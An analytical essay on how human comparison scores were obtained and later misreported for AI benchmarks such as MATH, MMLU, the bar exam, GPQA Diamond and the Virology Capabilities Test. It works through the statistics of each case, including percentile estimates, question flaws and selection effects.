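How the 2023 result compares with human performance depends heavily on which human score we use. The model scored 12 points above the average of 72% but almost 6 points below the medallist. With all six scores, we can see that it had passed the students who like mathematics but not the ones with strong contest records. We still can't give it a percentile, because interpolating one would require placing the students in a population first.

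Early expectations for models on MATH quickly went out of date. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues thought that even 40% would be impressive for a model. They estimated that, on the existing trend, reaching that score would take about 10^35 parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which they called impractical. Models have now largely solved MATH, according to *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025), and the mathematics section of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers newer tests instead.

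### From six people to "human performance"

The paper's own introduction was the first to leave out details of the test. It gives only the PhD student's score of approximately 40% and the medallist's 90%, without mentioning the 20 problems, the hour or the ban on calculators. It also omits the USAMO participant, who matched the medallist, so 90% looks like a score only a three-time gold medallist could reach. If the introduction had paired the medallist with the student who scored 75%, readers would have had a very different idea of how hard MATH is for someone who studies computer science.

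Later accounts often kept only the higher score. In an article on the *AI Index* (2024), an annual survey of the field by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, its editor Nestor Maslej compared a GPT-4-based model's score of roughly 84% with "the standard of 90%" set by a three-time gold medallist. That is accurate and makes clear whose score it was. New Atlas (2024) gave the same comparison as 84.3% against a "human baseline" of 90%. The article added that this doesn't mean the average human, but it didn't mention that the baseline came from 20 problems.

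The broader claims are harder to defend. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* listed competition-level mathematics among the tasks on which AI trailed humans, and Maslej repeated this in a Marketplace interview, *AI is surpassing humans in several areas, Stanford report says*. By then the best model had outscored four of the six students in the original test. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* put the best systems 7.9 percentage points ahead of "human performance" on MATH. The 97.9% in the table comes from adding this lead to the human figure, assuming that it was still 90%.

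The original conditions matter most when scores are this close. In 2023 the model was 5.7 points behind the medallist, which is little more than one problem out of 20. A person who could solve 84.3% of the full test set would get 18 or more on a random 20 about 37% of the time. So the medallist's score was weak evidence that the model was behind even this one person.

The 7.9-point lead in 2025 is less than two problems. Someone as accurate as the model would score 18 or lower about one time in 15, so luck in which problems were drawn is a less likely explanation this time. But the medallist missed both problems through arithmetic errors, and a calculator or a second look might have removed the lead. The result is reasonably good evidence that the model is ahead of a medallist who has an hour and works by hand, but weak evidence about a medallist with no time limit.

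In 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab used the two scores from the paper's introduction, 40% and 90%, in an analysis that puts models and groups of people on one scale of ability. It entered them as human scores on "MATH level 5", the hardest level, but noted that they were for all levels. Only some of the 20 problems would have come from level 5, and we don't know how either person did on those.

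The substitution may be harmless for the medallist, since neither mistake was due to the difficulty of the mathematics, but it could matter a lot for the PhD student. Someone who solves 40% of a mixed set has probably solved mostly easier problems, and might solve very few at level 5. Entering 40% as the level 5 score makes the student look better at mathematics than the test showed. It probably also raises the estimate for the "skilled generalists", a group the analysis defines with only a handful of scores, including this one.

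## Estimates taken from exam statistics: MMLU and the bar exam

Six people took the MATH test. A year earlier, many of the researchers behind MATH had published another benchmark, MMLU, with an expert score of 89.8% that was estimated rather than measured by giving experts the test.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice questions for the US Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). Each question has four options, so random guessing earns 25%.

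The MMLU paper gives two human scores. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay, had a measured score of 34.5%, though the sentence reporting it doesn't give the number of workers. The expert score of 89.8% is an estimate of a point in the distribution of test-takers' scores. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, scored 43.9%, which is above the crowd workers' score and far below the expert estimate.

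Random guessing alone would score about 25%, so the crowd workers knew fewer of the answers than their score suggests. If test-takers either know an answer or pick an option at random, those who score s% know about (s − 25)/75 of the answers. By this formula, the workers knew about 13% of the answers, GPT-3 about 25% and the estimated experts about 86%.

### How much of the 89.8% was guesswork

For each exam their questions came from, Hendrycks and colleagues used the accuracy of a 95th-percentile test-taker if they had it, and otherwise made what they call an educated guess. The one example they give is the USMLE, where the 95th percentile is around 87%. That figure applies to the Professional Medicine subject, which has 272 of the roughly 14,000 test questions, or 2%. It also comes from the real exam, and the practice questions may be easier or harder.

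The passage doesn't give the number of subjects, out of 57, that needed a guess, but the subject names allow a rough estimate. Fourteen include "High School", six include "College" and four include "Professional". Many of these 24 correspond to an obvious exam. High School Psychology, for example, has questions like those in Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take for college credit. If all 24 had usable statistics, that would leave 33 subjects, which contain just over half of the questions. A few of the 33 may have had exam data too, but no obvious exam covers Moral Scenarios or Miscellaneous, which includes pop culture.

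The true number of guesses may well be higher, because an exam's published results don't always include a 95th percentile. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has this problem with AP Biology. About 15% of candidates get the top grade, so the report can only place a model with that grade at the 85th percentile or higher. The grades don't show how many questions a candidate at the 95th percentile answers correctly.

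If the guesses cover half of the questions and are 5 points too high on average, the 89.8% estimate is about 2.5 points too high. An error of that size hardly mattered in 2020, when GPT-3 was 46 points behind, but it would matter a lot for a model at 88%. The method isn't precise enough to justify the decimal place.

### Could one person score 89.8%?

Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that people master several subjects but lack GPT-3's breadth. To estimate how rare an all-round expert would be, we can imagine that one population sits all 57 tests and that scores follow bell curves. We can also assume a correlation of 0.7 between results in any two subjects (0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one), which is high for subjects ranging from formal logic to nutrition. Even then, only about 1 person in 2,400 would reach the 95th percentile in every subject.

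Averaging 89.8% is easier than scoring that high in every subject, since a strong subject can make up for a weak one, but it still takes someone above the 95th percentile. Most people's strong and weak subjects partly cancel out, so people differ less in their averages than in any one subject, and an average this high is rarer than a single score this high. If every subject has the same spread of scores, a person who averages 89.8% is at about the 97.5th percentile when the correlation between subjects is 0.7, and at about the 99.8th when it is 0.3.

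No such population exists. A 95th-percentile scorer in High School Psychology is a strong teenager, and one in Professional Medicine is a strong medical student. The 89.8% is closer to the score of a team that sends one good candidate to each exam than to any individual's score.

Later in the paper, Hendrycks and colleagues round the estimate to 90% and apply it to each subject separately. They conclude that the models were subhuman in every subject because none reached 90% in any of them. But an average over 57 subjects can't serve as the standard for each one. By their own figure, a candidate at the 95th percentile of the USMLE scores around 87%, which would count as subhuman by this standard.

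### Faulty questions and the ceiling

A perfect expert would not score 100% on MMLU, because some of the questions are faulty. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 questions from each subject and estimated that 6.49% of the whole test has errors. They also write that more than 9% of the examples are incorrect, which doesn't match their full table. Only 1.42% of the questions have a wrong answer key. We calculated the right-hand column below ourselves, and it shows how much each flaw would lower the score of someone who knows everything.

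| Flaw | Share of questions (%) | Points a perfect expert loses |
|---|---|---|
| The key marks a wrong answer as correct | 1.42 | 1.4 |
| None of the options is correct | 0.62 | 0.5 |
| More than one option is correct | 1.54 | 0.8 |
| The question or its options are unclear | 2.91 | 0 to 2.2 |

We assume that the expert guesses when no option is correct and chooses between two when several are. The expert then scores about 97% if they can work out what the unclear questions mean, and about 95% if they have to guess. So the flaws don't create a ceiling near 90%, and a model that scores 93% may know more than the estimated expert. The flaws do lower the estimated expert's score. Under the same assumptions, someone who would get 89.8% on a corrected test would get about 86% or 87% on the published one.

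In some subjects the ceiling is much lower. Gema and colleagues found flaws in 57 of the 100 virology questions, including 33 with wrong answer keys. A perfect virologist would score between 50% and 62% on the full set. Consistent with this, the best models in the comparison scored about 60% on virology as published and 91% to 93% on the sound questions. An expert score of 90% was therefore impossible on the published test. Nobody could have learned this from exam statistics, but three or four virologists would have exposed it in an afternoon by taking the test.

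Professional Medicine had one flawed question in 100, so the 87% can't be put down to bad questions.

A model can also score above the ceiling if it has memorised the published answers. Gema and colleagues see possible evidence of this in Professional Law and Formal Logic, where some models did at least as well on the flawed questions as on the sound ones. A total score well above 97% would raise the same suspicion.

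GPT-3's score is now out of date. By 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 93% on the Logical Fallacies questions, and other researchers had built a harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The method Hendrycks and colleagues used to get the expert score is still of interest.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

For MMLU, Hendrycks and colleagues fixed a percentile and estimated the score, whereas OpenAI had its model's score on the American bar exam and needed the percentile. The Uniform Bar Exam (UBE), which many US states use to license lawyers, has 400 points. Half come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from six essays and two written practical tasks.

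In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored 298 on a simulated bar exam, which OpenAI put at around the 90th percentile. GPT-3.5, its predecessor, had scored 213, at around the 10th. The law professors Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito helped run the exam, and ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* gives their total for GPT-4 as 297.

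The source of the percentile was hard to find. The organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles for it. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, checked the references in OpenAI's report and found none that covered the UBE. The best clue was a footnote in an early draft by Katz, Bommarito and their co-authors, which mentions a percentile chart from "a recent exam administration". On that chart, GPT-4 would be approaching the 90th percentile and GPT-3.5 would be below the 10th.

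The most prominent charts of this kind come from Illinois, which published them for its similar exam until 2019. On the February 2019 chart, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile. This fits GPT-4 well, and Martínez concludes that the claim reflects February results. This is an inference, since the chart is not named by OpenAI or in the footnote. GPT-3.5 fits less well, because its score of 213 would be at about the 2nd percentile in February. OpenAI may have changed the footnote's "below the 10th" to "around the 10th".

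### Why February candidates are different

Most people who take the exam in February already failed it in July. In Illinois, 426 repeat candidates and 284 first-timers took the February 2021 exam. Repeat candidates do much worse than first-timers, with pass rates of 35% and 62% in Illinois in February 2023. The median score on the Illinois charts was about 264 in February and 282 in July. GPT-4 could therefore outrank most February candidates with a score only moderately above the July median.

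Martínez worked out the model's rank in four populations:

| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam (298) | Multiple choice (158) | Written half (140) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The top two rows come from the Illinois charts. For the others Martínez had no chart and assumed a bell curve, as we did for the two programmers. Official data gave him an average of 143.8 for first-timers on the multiple-choice half. The examiners scale the written half to match, so he doubled this to get 287.6 for the whole exam. He then calculated the standard deviation from the pass mark and the pass rate in New York:

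σ = (x − μ)/z

Here x is the pass mark, μ is the average and z is the z-score of the share of candidates who failed. His percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 35.5 points. GPT-4 scored 10.4 points above the average, or 0.29 standard deviations, which puts it at the 62nd percentile.

To rank GPT-4 among people who passed, Martínez removed everyone who scored below 270, the most common pass mark. By his figures, 31% of first-time takers scored below 270 and 62% scored below GPT-4, so GPT-4 outscored (62 − 31)/(100 − 31), or 45%, of the rest. He gives 48% in his abstract, but in his tables a score of 300 is at the 48th percentile and GPT-4's 298 is at the 45th.

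Combining a national average with a pass rate from one state weakens the estimate, but it has little effect on GPT-4's rank among first-timers because its score is so close to the average. A standard deviation of 30 would put it at the 64th percentile, and one of 40 at the 60th. Its rank among those who passed is more sensitive and would vary between about the 50th and 41st percentiles.

The 15th percentile for written work is probably a little too low. Martínez treated everyone who scored below 135 on the written half as having failed, but some of them pass because of their multiple-choice score. He acknowledges that the assumption is implausible and argues that the errors on the two halves balance out, but that doesn't correct the rank for writing alone. We calculate that GPT-4 is at about the 18th percentile of those who passed if the two halves have a correlation of 0.8, and at about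 the 21st if the correlation is 0.6, so roughly four out of five people who passed scored higher on the written half.

The right row depends on the claim. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* reports that Martínez favoured a comparison with first-time candidates, or with those who passed if the percentile is meant to compare GPT-4 with actual lawyers. That seems right to us, and we find it hard to think of a claim for which February candidates would be the natural choice. But the exam is an odd way to rank lawyers, because candidates need only pass and, unlike olympiad contestants, have little reason to aim higher. Martínez also doubts that it is a good measure of a lawyer's competence.

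### Was 298 the right score?

Martínez repeated the multiple-choice half, and GPT-4 answered 75.6% of the questions correctly, close to the original test's 75.7%. The two sets of instructions from the original test produced similar results, but Martínez thought they might be too alike to show an effect, so he tried two that differed more. GPT-4 got 70.9% when simply asked to answer the question and 79.5% when the instructions included sample questions and answers. Among people who passed, those scores are at the 48th and 82nd percentiles, a gap of 34 points. By comparison, measuring GPT-4 against July instead of February candidates changes its percentile by 9 points on the multiple-choice half and by about 22 on the whole exam.

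He was less confident in the 140 points for written work. Official graders train for the task, use a detailed marking guide and don't know whose work they are reading. In the original test, lawyers who co-wrote the paper compared GPT-4's essays with good answers that Maryland had published. Nobody knows what marks those answers had received. Katz and his co-authors also sent blinded samples to independent lawyers, who gave marks that were as high or higher, but they had no official marking guide either.

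If GPT-4's written answers should have scored 9 points lower, it would fall to about the 24th percentile of first-timers on the written half. Its total score would be 289, which we calculate is around the 52nd percentile of first-timers and the 30th percentile of those who passed.

Katz and his co-authors had acknowledged that essay grading varies, but argued that an error large enough to turn a pass into a fail was unlikely, given the published answers and multiple reviewers. Martínez agrees, since 298 is 28 points above the usual pass mark, but he disputes the percentile rank. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reported that the original researchers rejected his conclusion. Fast Company Middle East correctly pointed out that bar exam results don't come as percentiles, which counts against the 90th-percentile estimate as much as the 62nd.

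Later researchers have used the lower figures. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a paper on training small models for the exam, repeats the 68th, 45th and 15th percentiles. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these percentiles don't describe current models. If OpenAI's report had named the percentile chart it used, any reader could have checked in 2023 which test-takers GPT-4 was being compared with.

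### Asking judges what people would score

The dispute over the bar exam involved real scores, whereas much of MMLU's 89.8% figure came from someone's judgement of how well other people would do. Examiners have long experience with such judgements. To set a pass mark for a new test, they often use the Angoff method, which dates from 1971.

Judges who know the subject imagine a borderline candidate, someone only just competent enough to pass. For each question, they estimate the percentage of such candidates who would answer correctly. *The influence of performance data on awarders' estimates in Angoff awarding meetings* describes a version with two rounds, in which judges first make their estimates alone at home and then discuss the difficulty of the questions at a meeting. Tavakol explains in *Intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* that the pass mark is the sum of the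 average estimates for each question. If three judges say 50%, 60% and 70% for a question, it contributes 0.6 marks, so fifty such questions would give a pass mark of 30.

A benchmark maker could use the same procedure to estimate the 95th-percentile score by asking the judges to picture someone at that percentile. This would take more work than making one guess per subject, but readers could see the judges' estimates and how much they disagreed.

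In *Teachers' Ability To Estimate Item Difficulty*, Impara and Plake (1998) asked 26 sixth-grade teachers to predict how their own pupils would do on a 50-question science test, then compared the predictions with the results of 724 pupils. The predictions were not very accurate for the pupils as a whole and were less accurate for the borderline ones. Impara and Plake concluded that this use of the Angoff method may be questionable.

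This is a reason to doubt estimated distribution points. The teachers knew the subject, the age group and the individual children, whereas someone who estimates the 95th percentile on a new benchmark may never have met anyone at that level. The teachers also found it harder to predict a particular part of the distribution than the average, and estimating a distribution point means predicting a particular part. This is one study of schoolchildren, and borderline pupils may be harder to picture than top candidates, but we expect most benchmark makers to do worse than these teachers.

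Adding judges makes their average estimate more accurate only if their errors differ. If 26 judges each make independent errors of about 15 points, their average will typically be off by about 3 points. If they all also overrate the candidates by 10 points, perhaps because people who know an answer find it hard to imagine not knowing it, the average will be about 10 points too high no matter how many judges there are.

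Testing even a few people may be better than relying on expert judgement. *Comparing small sample equating with Angoff judgement for linking cut scores* (2020) reports that results from fewer than ten test-takers can match the true difficulty of questions more closely than expert judgement does. The comparison is about which questions are harder than others, so it doesn't show that ten people are enough to locate the 95th percentile. But it undermines the idea that a panel of experts is a safe substitute when a benchmark maker can find only a few participants.

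Judges may estimate relative difficulty better if they only have to decide which of two questions is harder, rather than estimate percentages. *How useful is comparative judgement of item difficulty for standard maintaining?* describes studies that use this easier task. A benchmark maker would still need real results on some of the questions to turn the resulting order into scores.

### Giving more weight to accurate experts

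*Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* describes Roger Cooke's method, also known as the Classical Model. Experts answer the questions of interest along with calibration questions from their field, to which the organisers already know the answers. The organisers then combine the experts' judgements, giving more weight to experts who did well on the calibration questions.

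In the usual version, experts give a low, a middle and a high value for each quantity, chosen so that the truth should be below the low value 5% of the time, below the middle value half of the time and above the high value 5% of the time. *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, by Hanea and Nane, describes the two scores that determine the experts' weights. The calibration score measures how well the stated probabilities match the true answers, and the information score is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts with very poor calibration can get zero weight.

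The calibration score comes from a statistical test. With N calibration questions, the organisers calculate

T = 2N × Σ s_i ln(s_i/p_i)

where s_i is the share of true answers that fell into each of the four intervals and p_i is the share that should have (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%). The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance, which the organisers read from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

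Suppose two people estimate the 95th-percentile scores on ten exams for which we have the real figures. For Anna, one true score is below her low value, four are between her low and middle values, and five are between her middle and high values. Her T is 1.5 and her calibration score is 0.68. Ben is overconfident, with three true scores below his low values and three above his high values. Of the other four, two are below his middle values and two are above. His T is 15 and his calibration score is 0.002. If their ranges are equally narrow, Anna gets almost 400 times as much weight as Ben. If Ben were twice as informative as Anna, she would still get almost 200 times as much.

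Hendrycks and colleagues could have run a simple version of this check. Before guessing the 95th percentile in subjects without exam data, they could have predicted the 87% on the USMLE and the other known results. Readers would then have had some idea of whether the guesses were typically off by 2 points or 15.

Calibration questions are useful only if they resemble the real ones, and someone who can predict medical students' scores may not know how well people do on pop culture questions. Weights based on ten questions also depend partly on luck, and they will look better on those ten than on new ones. Hanea and Nane call the method fairly demanding, and for a short benchmark it could take longer than finding a few people to sit the test.

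## Specialists and outsiders in science: GPQA and the Virology Capabilities Test

The human scores for MATH came from six volunteers, and those for MMLU were partly guesses. For GPQA, a science benchmark released in November 2023, David Rein and colleagues hired people who had or were pursuing doctorates and paid them almost $100 an hour on average.

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) has 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. A specialist wrote each question. Two other specialists in the same field then tried to answer it, as did three highly skilled people from other fields, whom we will call outsiders.

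Specialists answered 65% of GPQA questions correctly and outsiders 34%, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). The outsiders could search the web freely and averaged over half an hour per question. In a post quoted by DailyAI, Rein pointed out that the specialists also had internet access.

Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the 34% scored by GPQA's outsiders, because they earned large bonuses for correct answers, while the MATH students had little reason to check their work. The benchmark cost about $120,000. A rough budget for one question is 30 minutes for the writer, 15 for each specialist and 20 for each outsider, which adds up to two hours of paid time, or about $200.

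### What the gap between the groups shows

On its own, the 34% that Rein and colleagues reported for outsiders could mean either that the questions are very hard or that they have no right answers. The specialists' 65% rules out the second explanation for much of the test, because people who guess don't match an answer key that often.

The specialists' 65% would be just as hard to interpret alone, because we wouldn't know whether any clever person with a search engine and half an hour could do as well. The outsiders were clever people with those resources, and they scored about half as much.

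Both groups had a similar level of education and could use the web, so most of the 31-point gap probably comes from knowing the field. If we correct for guessing as we did with MMLU, the specialists knew the answers to about 53% of the questions and the outsiders to about 12%.

The two averages also give a rough scale for judging models. When GPQA came out, GPT-4 scored 39%, slightly above the outsiders and far below the specialists. We can't work out GPT-4's percentile from these averages, and some outsiders may have scored higher than some specialists.

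The specialists' score also depends on the quality of the questions, because a specialist who disagrees with the answer key may be right. In about a quarter of the disagreements, the specialists' comments showed that they had made a mistake. If we count those questions as sound, agreement between specialists and question writers rises from 65% to about 74% (65 + 35/4). Up to 26% of the questions may therefore be faulty, though some of the remaining disagreements will be mistakes that the specialists never noticed.

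### How the Diamond questions changed the human scores

Most developers now report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) describes these as questions that the specialists, and at most one of the three outsiders, answered correctly. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* gives much the same description.

Diamond includes questions that both specialists answered correctly, but Rein and colleagues also kept questions that one specialist got right and the other got wrong through a clear mistake. This is why the specialists' recorded score on Diamond is 81.2% rather than 100%. If that figure counts both specialists on all 198 questions, about 74 questions must have been included this way.

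The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists three human scores for Diamond, which we can compare with the two for the full pool of questions:

| People | Full pool | Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA's own specialists | 65% | 81.2% |
| GPQA's own outsiders | 34% | 21.9% |
| Experts whom OpenAI recruited later | – | 69.7% |

The outsiders' score on Diamond is below the 25% expected from guessing. Some questions may mislead people who don't know the field, but the selection rule could have produced the low score without any such questions.

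Suppose that all questions are equally hard and that each outsider has the same chance p of answering correctly. Rein and colleagues keep a question only if none or one of the three outsiders gets it right. The probabilities of those two outcomes are (1 − p)³ and 3p(1 − p)². Among the questions they keep, the outsiders' recorded score is

p/(1 + 2p)

People who guess at random have a p of 0.25 and a recorded score of 16.7%. Outsiders with a true accuracy of 34% would have a recorded score of 20.2%, close to the actual 21.9%, so selection alone could explain nearly all of the drop from 34%. The highest score the rule allows is 33.3%, which outsiders would get if exactly one of them answered each question correctly.

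A new group of outsiders would very likely do better than 21.9%, because nobody would have removed the questions they happened to get right. They might still score below 34% if Diamond really is harder for outsiders. Only a new test could show how well they would do, and until then 21.9% is a poor estimate of a clever outsider's score.

The same effect raised the specialists' score. When a specialist guessed correctly, the guess helped get the question into Diamond and then counted towards the 81.2%. The experts OpenAI recruited had no part in choosing the questions, so this bias doesn't affect their 69.7%.

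It doesn't follow that selection explains the whole difference of 11.5 points. Selection also removed faulty questions, which should help any specialist. If 26% of the pool really was faulty and specialists matched the key on those questions only by chance, they must have scored about 79% on the sound ones:

(0.65 − 0.26 × 0.25)/0.74 = 0.79

On a subset with few faulty questions, new specialists of the same ability should then have scored close to 80%. OpenAI's recruits scored about ten points lower. Either far fewer than 26% of the questions in the pool were faulty, or the recruits were less skilled, less motivated or less closely matched to the questions than Rein's specialists. OpenAI didn't state in its announcement how many people it recruited, how it assigned the questions or how much time people had to answer.

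### Which expert score should a model beat?

OpenAI recruited its experts to test o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. The company announced in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that o1 was the first model to surpass human experts on Diamond. With one attempt per question, o1 scored 77.3%, above the recruits' 69.7% but below the 81.2% of GPQA's own specialists. Whether OpenAI's claim holds therefore depends on which group we compare o1 with.

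We think the recruits' score is the better choice, since selection inflated the other score by an unknown amount. Their 69.7% is still imprecise. It equals 138 correct answers out of 198, which would fit one answer per question. Under that assumption, the Wilson interval runs from 63% to 76%, and o1's score is only just above it. The true uncertainty is larger, because one weak expert could have answered many of the questions.

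The overall score also hides large differences between subjects. o1 scored 92.8% in physics, 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. The announcement doesn't give separate scores for physicists, biologists and chemists, so o1 may well have outscored the physicists but scored below the chemists. OpenAI warned that o1 was better than a PhD at some problems that a PhD should be able to solve, but not more capable in all respects.

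Later accounts use several versions of the expert score:

- Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* puts the specialists' 65% and the outsiders' 34% next to Diamond, although both scores come from the full pool.
- The UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA* page gives 69.7% and credits it to the GPQA paper.
- OpenAI later wrote that GPT-4 had been below "the expert baseline of 70%" when GPQA came out, although it recruited its own experts for the o1 comparison.
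- Stanford's 2026 AI Index uses 81.2%, as R&D World reports.

Of the 138 models and settings that Vals AI has tested on Diamond, 96 scored above 69.7%, and 65 of those also scored above 81.2%. Whether the other 31 of the 96 did better than experts depends on which experts they are compared with.

GPQA Diamond no longer separates the strongest models well. On 1 September 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Vals AI's list with 95.45%, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol with 95.20% and Grok 4.6 with 94.70%. Fewer than two questions separate first place from third. Vals AI has stopped testing new models on it because the scores have saturated, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) also calls GPQA clearly saturated.

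The leading model disagrees with the answer key on only nine of Diamond's 198 questions. A model could hardly score that high if many of the key's answers were wrong, unless it had memorised the published answers or learned to predict the writers' mistakes. So Diamond probably has few faulty questions, and the experts' 69.7% was well below the highest achievable score.

These results support the claim that current models answer such questions more accurately than the average specialist. They don't show what share of specialists a model would beat, because individual scores aren't available for either group. We do have that comparison for virology.

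### How the Virology Capabilities Test ranks models

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a benchmark by the Center for AI Safety and SecureBio, which works to prevent pandemics. Its 322 questions, 221 of which include an image, describe laboratory experiments that have gone wrong or need a next step. SecureBio wanted to measure practical knowledge that researchers usually pick up from colleagues, since a model that has it could help people develop vaccines or misuse viruses.

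According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, virologists with an average of almost six years' research experience contributed over 500 questions for the test, many drawn from problems in their own laboratories. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then dropped questions that non-experts could answer with a web search.

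To get a human baseline, SecureBio asked virologists which methods they knew best and gave each one questions on those methods. Reportedly, 36 virologists took part. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, they had internet access. They averaged 22.1% on these questions, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test.

The virologists' score of 22.1% doesn't have the bias of the Diamond scores. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), the virologists hadn't written or reviewed the questions they answered. Their mistakes and lucky guesses therefore didn't affect which questions were in the test.

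We still can't compare the virologists' 22.1% directly with o3's 43.8%, because they answered different sets of questions. The questions on the virologists' favourite methods may be the hardest ones. SecureBio dealt with this by scoring o3 again on only the questions each virologist answered, and o3 beat 94% of the virologists.

### Why matching by question works

Suppose one virologist scores 30% on questions where a model scores 40%, and another scores 20% on questions where the model scores 10%. The first virologist has the higher score, but only the second beat the model. Ranking people by raw scores can therefore be misleading when some of them got harder questions than others.

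Comparing the model with each person on the same questions keeps the comparison fair, because the difficulty of the questions affects both. SecureBio could therefore test each person on a small part of the benchmark and still combine the results. Asking everyone all 322 questions would have taken far longer, and most of the questions would have been outside each person's speciality.

The resulting percentile ranks the model against virologists who each answer questions in their own speciality. Virologists answering questions from the whole field would presumably score lower, so the model would beat even more of them. VCT is therefore a hard test of whether models match specialists, but it doesn't measure how they rank among virologists on virology in general. The rank also depends on the specialists' own judgement of what they are good at.

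The virologists can't be ranked against each other, since they answered different questions. The order of models can also differ between score and percentile. o1 solved 35.4% of the whole test and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 37.6%, but o1 was at the 89th percentile and Gemini at the 81st. Questions on methods that many virologists chose count several times in the percentile, and a question that nobody received doesn't count at all. Beating a virologist by one question also counts as much as beating them by ten.

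Small sets of questions add noise, which tends to pull a strong model's percentile towards the middle. For example, if virologists' true accuracies average 22.1% with a standard deviation of 10 points, a model with a true accuracy of 43.8% is better than about 98.5% of them. But if each comparison uses only 20 questions, luck moves each virologist's score by about 9 points and the model's by about 11, so the model would score higher in only about 89% of comparisons. The noise would be a little smaller if the calculation accounted for some questions being hard for everyone.

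### One virologist more or less

The published percentiles are consistent with a group of 36 people. The 94th percentile corresponds to 34 out of 36, the 89th to 32, the 81st to 29 and the 75th to 27. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was at the 75th percentile.

If o3 had beaten one fewer virologist, it would have been at the 92nd percentile, and with one more it would have been at the 97th. In a close comparison, a single question could have changed the result. Different accounts of VCT disagree by similar amounts. AI Frontiers puts o3 at the 95th percentile, while SecureBio puts it at the 94th. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, AI Frontiers gives the 67th percentile and another account gives the 61st, a difference of two virologists.

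The choice of virologists is a larger source of uncertainty. If the 36 were a random sample of all virologists with similar experience, the Wilson interval for o3 would run from about the 82nd to the 98th percentile. But SecureBio recruited them at a conference and by email, so they weren't a random sample. Virologists at the best-known laboratories may have been too busy to take part, or those who enjoy difficult questions may have been more eager to.

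The main result still holds. By any of these figures, o3 scored higher than most of the virologists on questions they had said were in their own speciality.

### What does it mean to beat a virologist at this?

An average of 22.1% seems very low for people answering questions about the methods they know best. SecureBio points out that the answer key represents the consensus of a few virologists. It interprets the results to mean that individual experts are worse than expected at identifying that consensus, and that models have learned it from the writings of many specialists.

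Results on another biology test make this plausible. For the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI rewrote 108 questions from ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures, to require written answers. It gave them to 19 scientists with PhDs and over a year of laboratory experience. The median scientist scored 42%, while the group's consensus scored 54%.

Question format also affects scores. AI Frontiers gives an expert average of 79% on the multiple-choice form of ProtocolQA, almost twice the median on OpenAI's version. Different people took the two versions, but a difference that large is probably mostly due to the format.

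The human average of 22.1% on VCT may not apply to similar tests. The same model card reports results on 350 other virology questions from SecureBio, where the human average was 40%. A model that scored 38% on that set would be below the human average, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% on VCT and beat four out of five virologists.

VCT measures advice rather than laboratory work, and someone who gets the right advice may still fail to carry it out. SecureBio expected later studies to examine whether AI help improves the results of real experiments.

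### A virologist six standard deviations above average

Because VCT has percentiles for a series of models, one can try to calculate how fast they are moving through the human range. A forum commenter did this by converting each percentile into a z-score, as we did for the two programmers:

| Model | Date in the comment | Score on the whole test | Percentile | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | June 2023 | 16.8% | 43rd | −0.18 |
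| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | 25.4% | 61st | 0.28 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 26.9% | 69th | 0.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version | October 2024 | 33.6% | 75th | 0.67 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 35.4% | 89th | 1.23 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | 94th | 1.55 |

The commenter found that models had gained about 0.90 standard deviations (SDs) a year, and from this predicted a model as good as a +6 SD virologist around 2030.

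A straight line fitted to the six points gives the same rate and reaches +6 in May 2030. The line describes the past reasonably well. Models went from slightly below the median virologist to ahead of nine in ten in about two years. The z-scores assume that virologists' abilities follow a bell curve, but that assumption does little harm within the range of the 36 people, because the percentiles there are measured.

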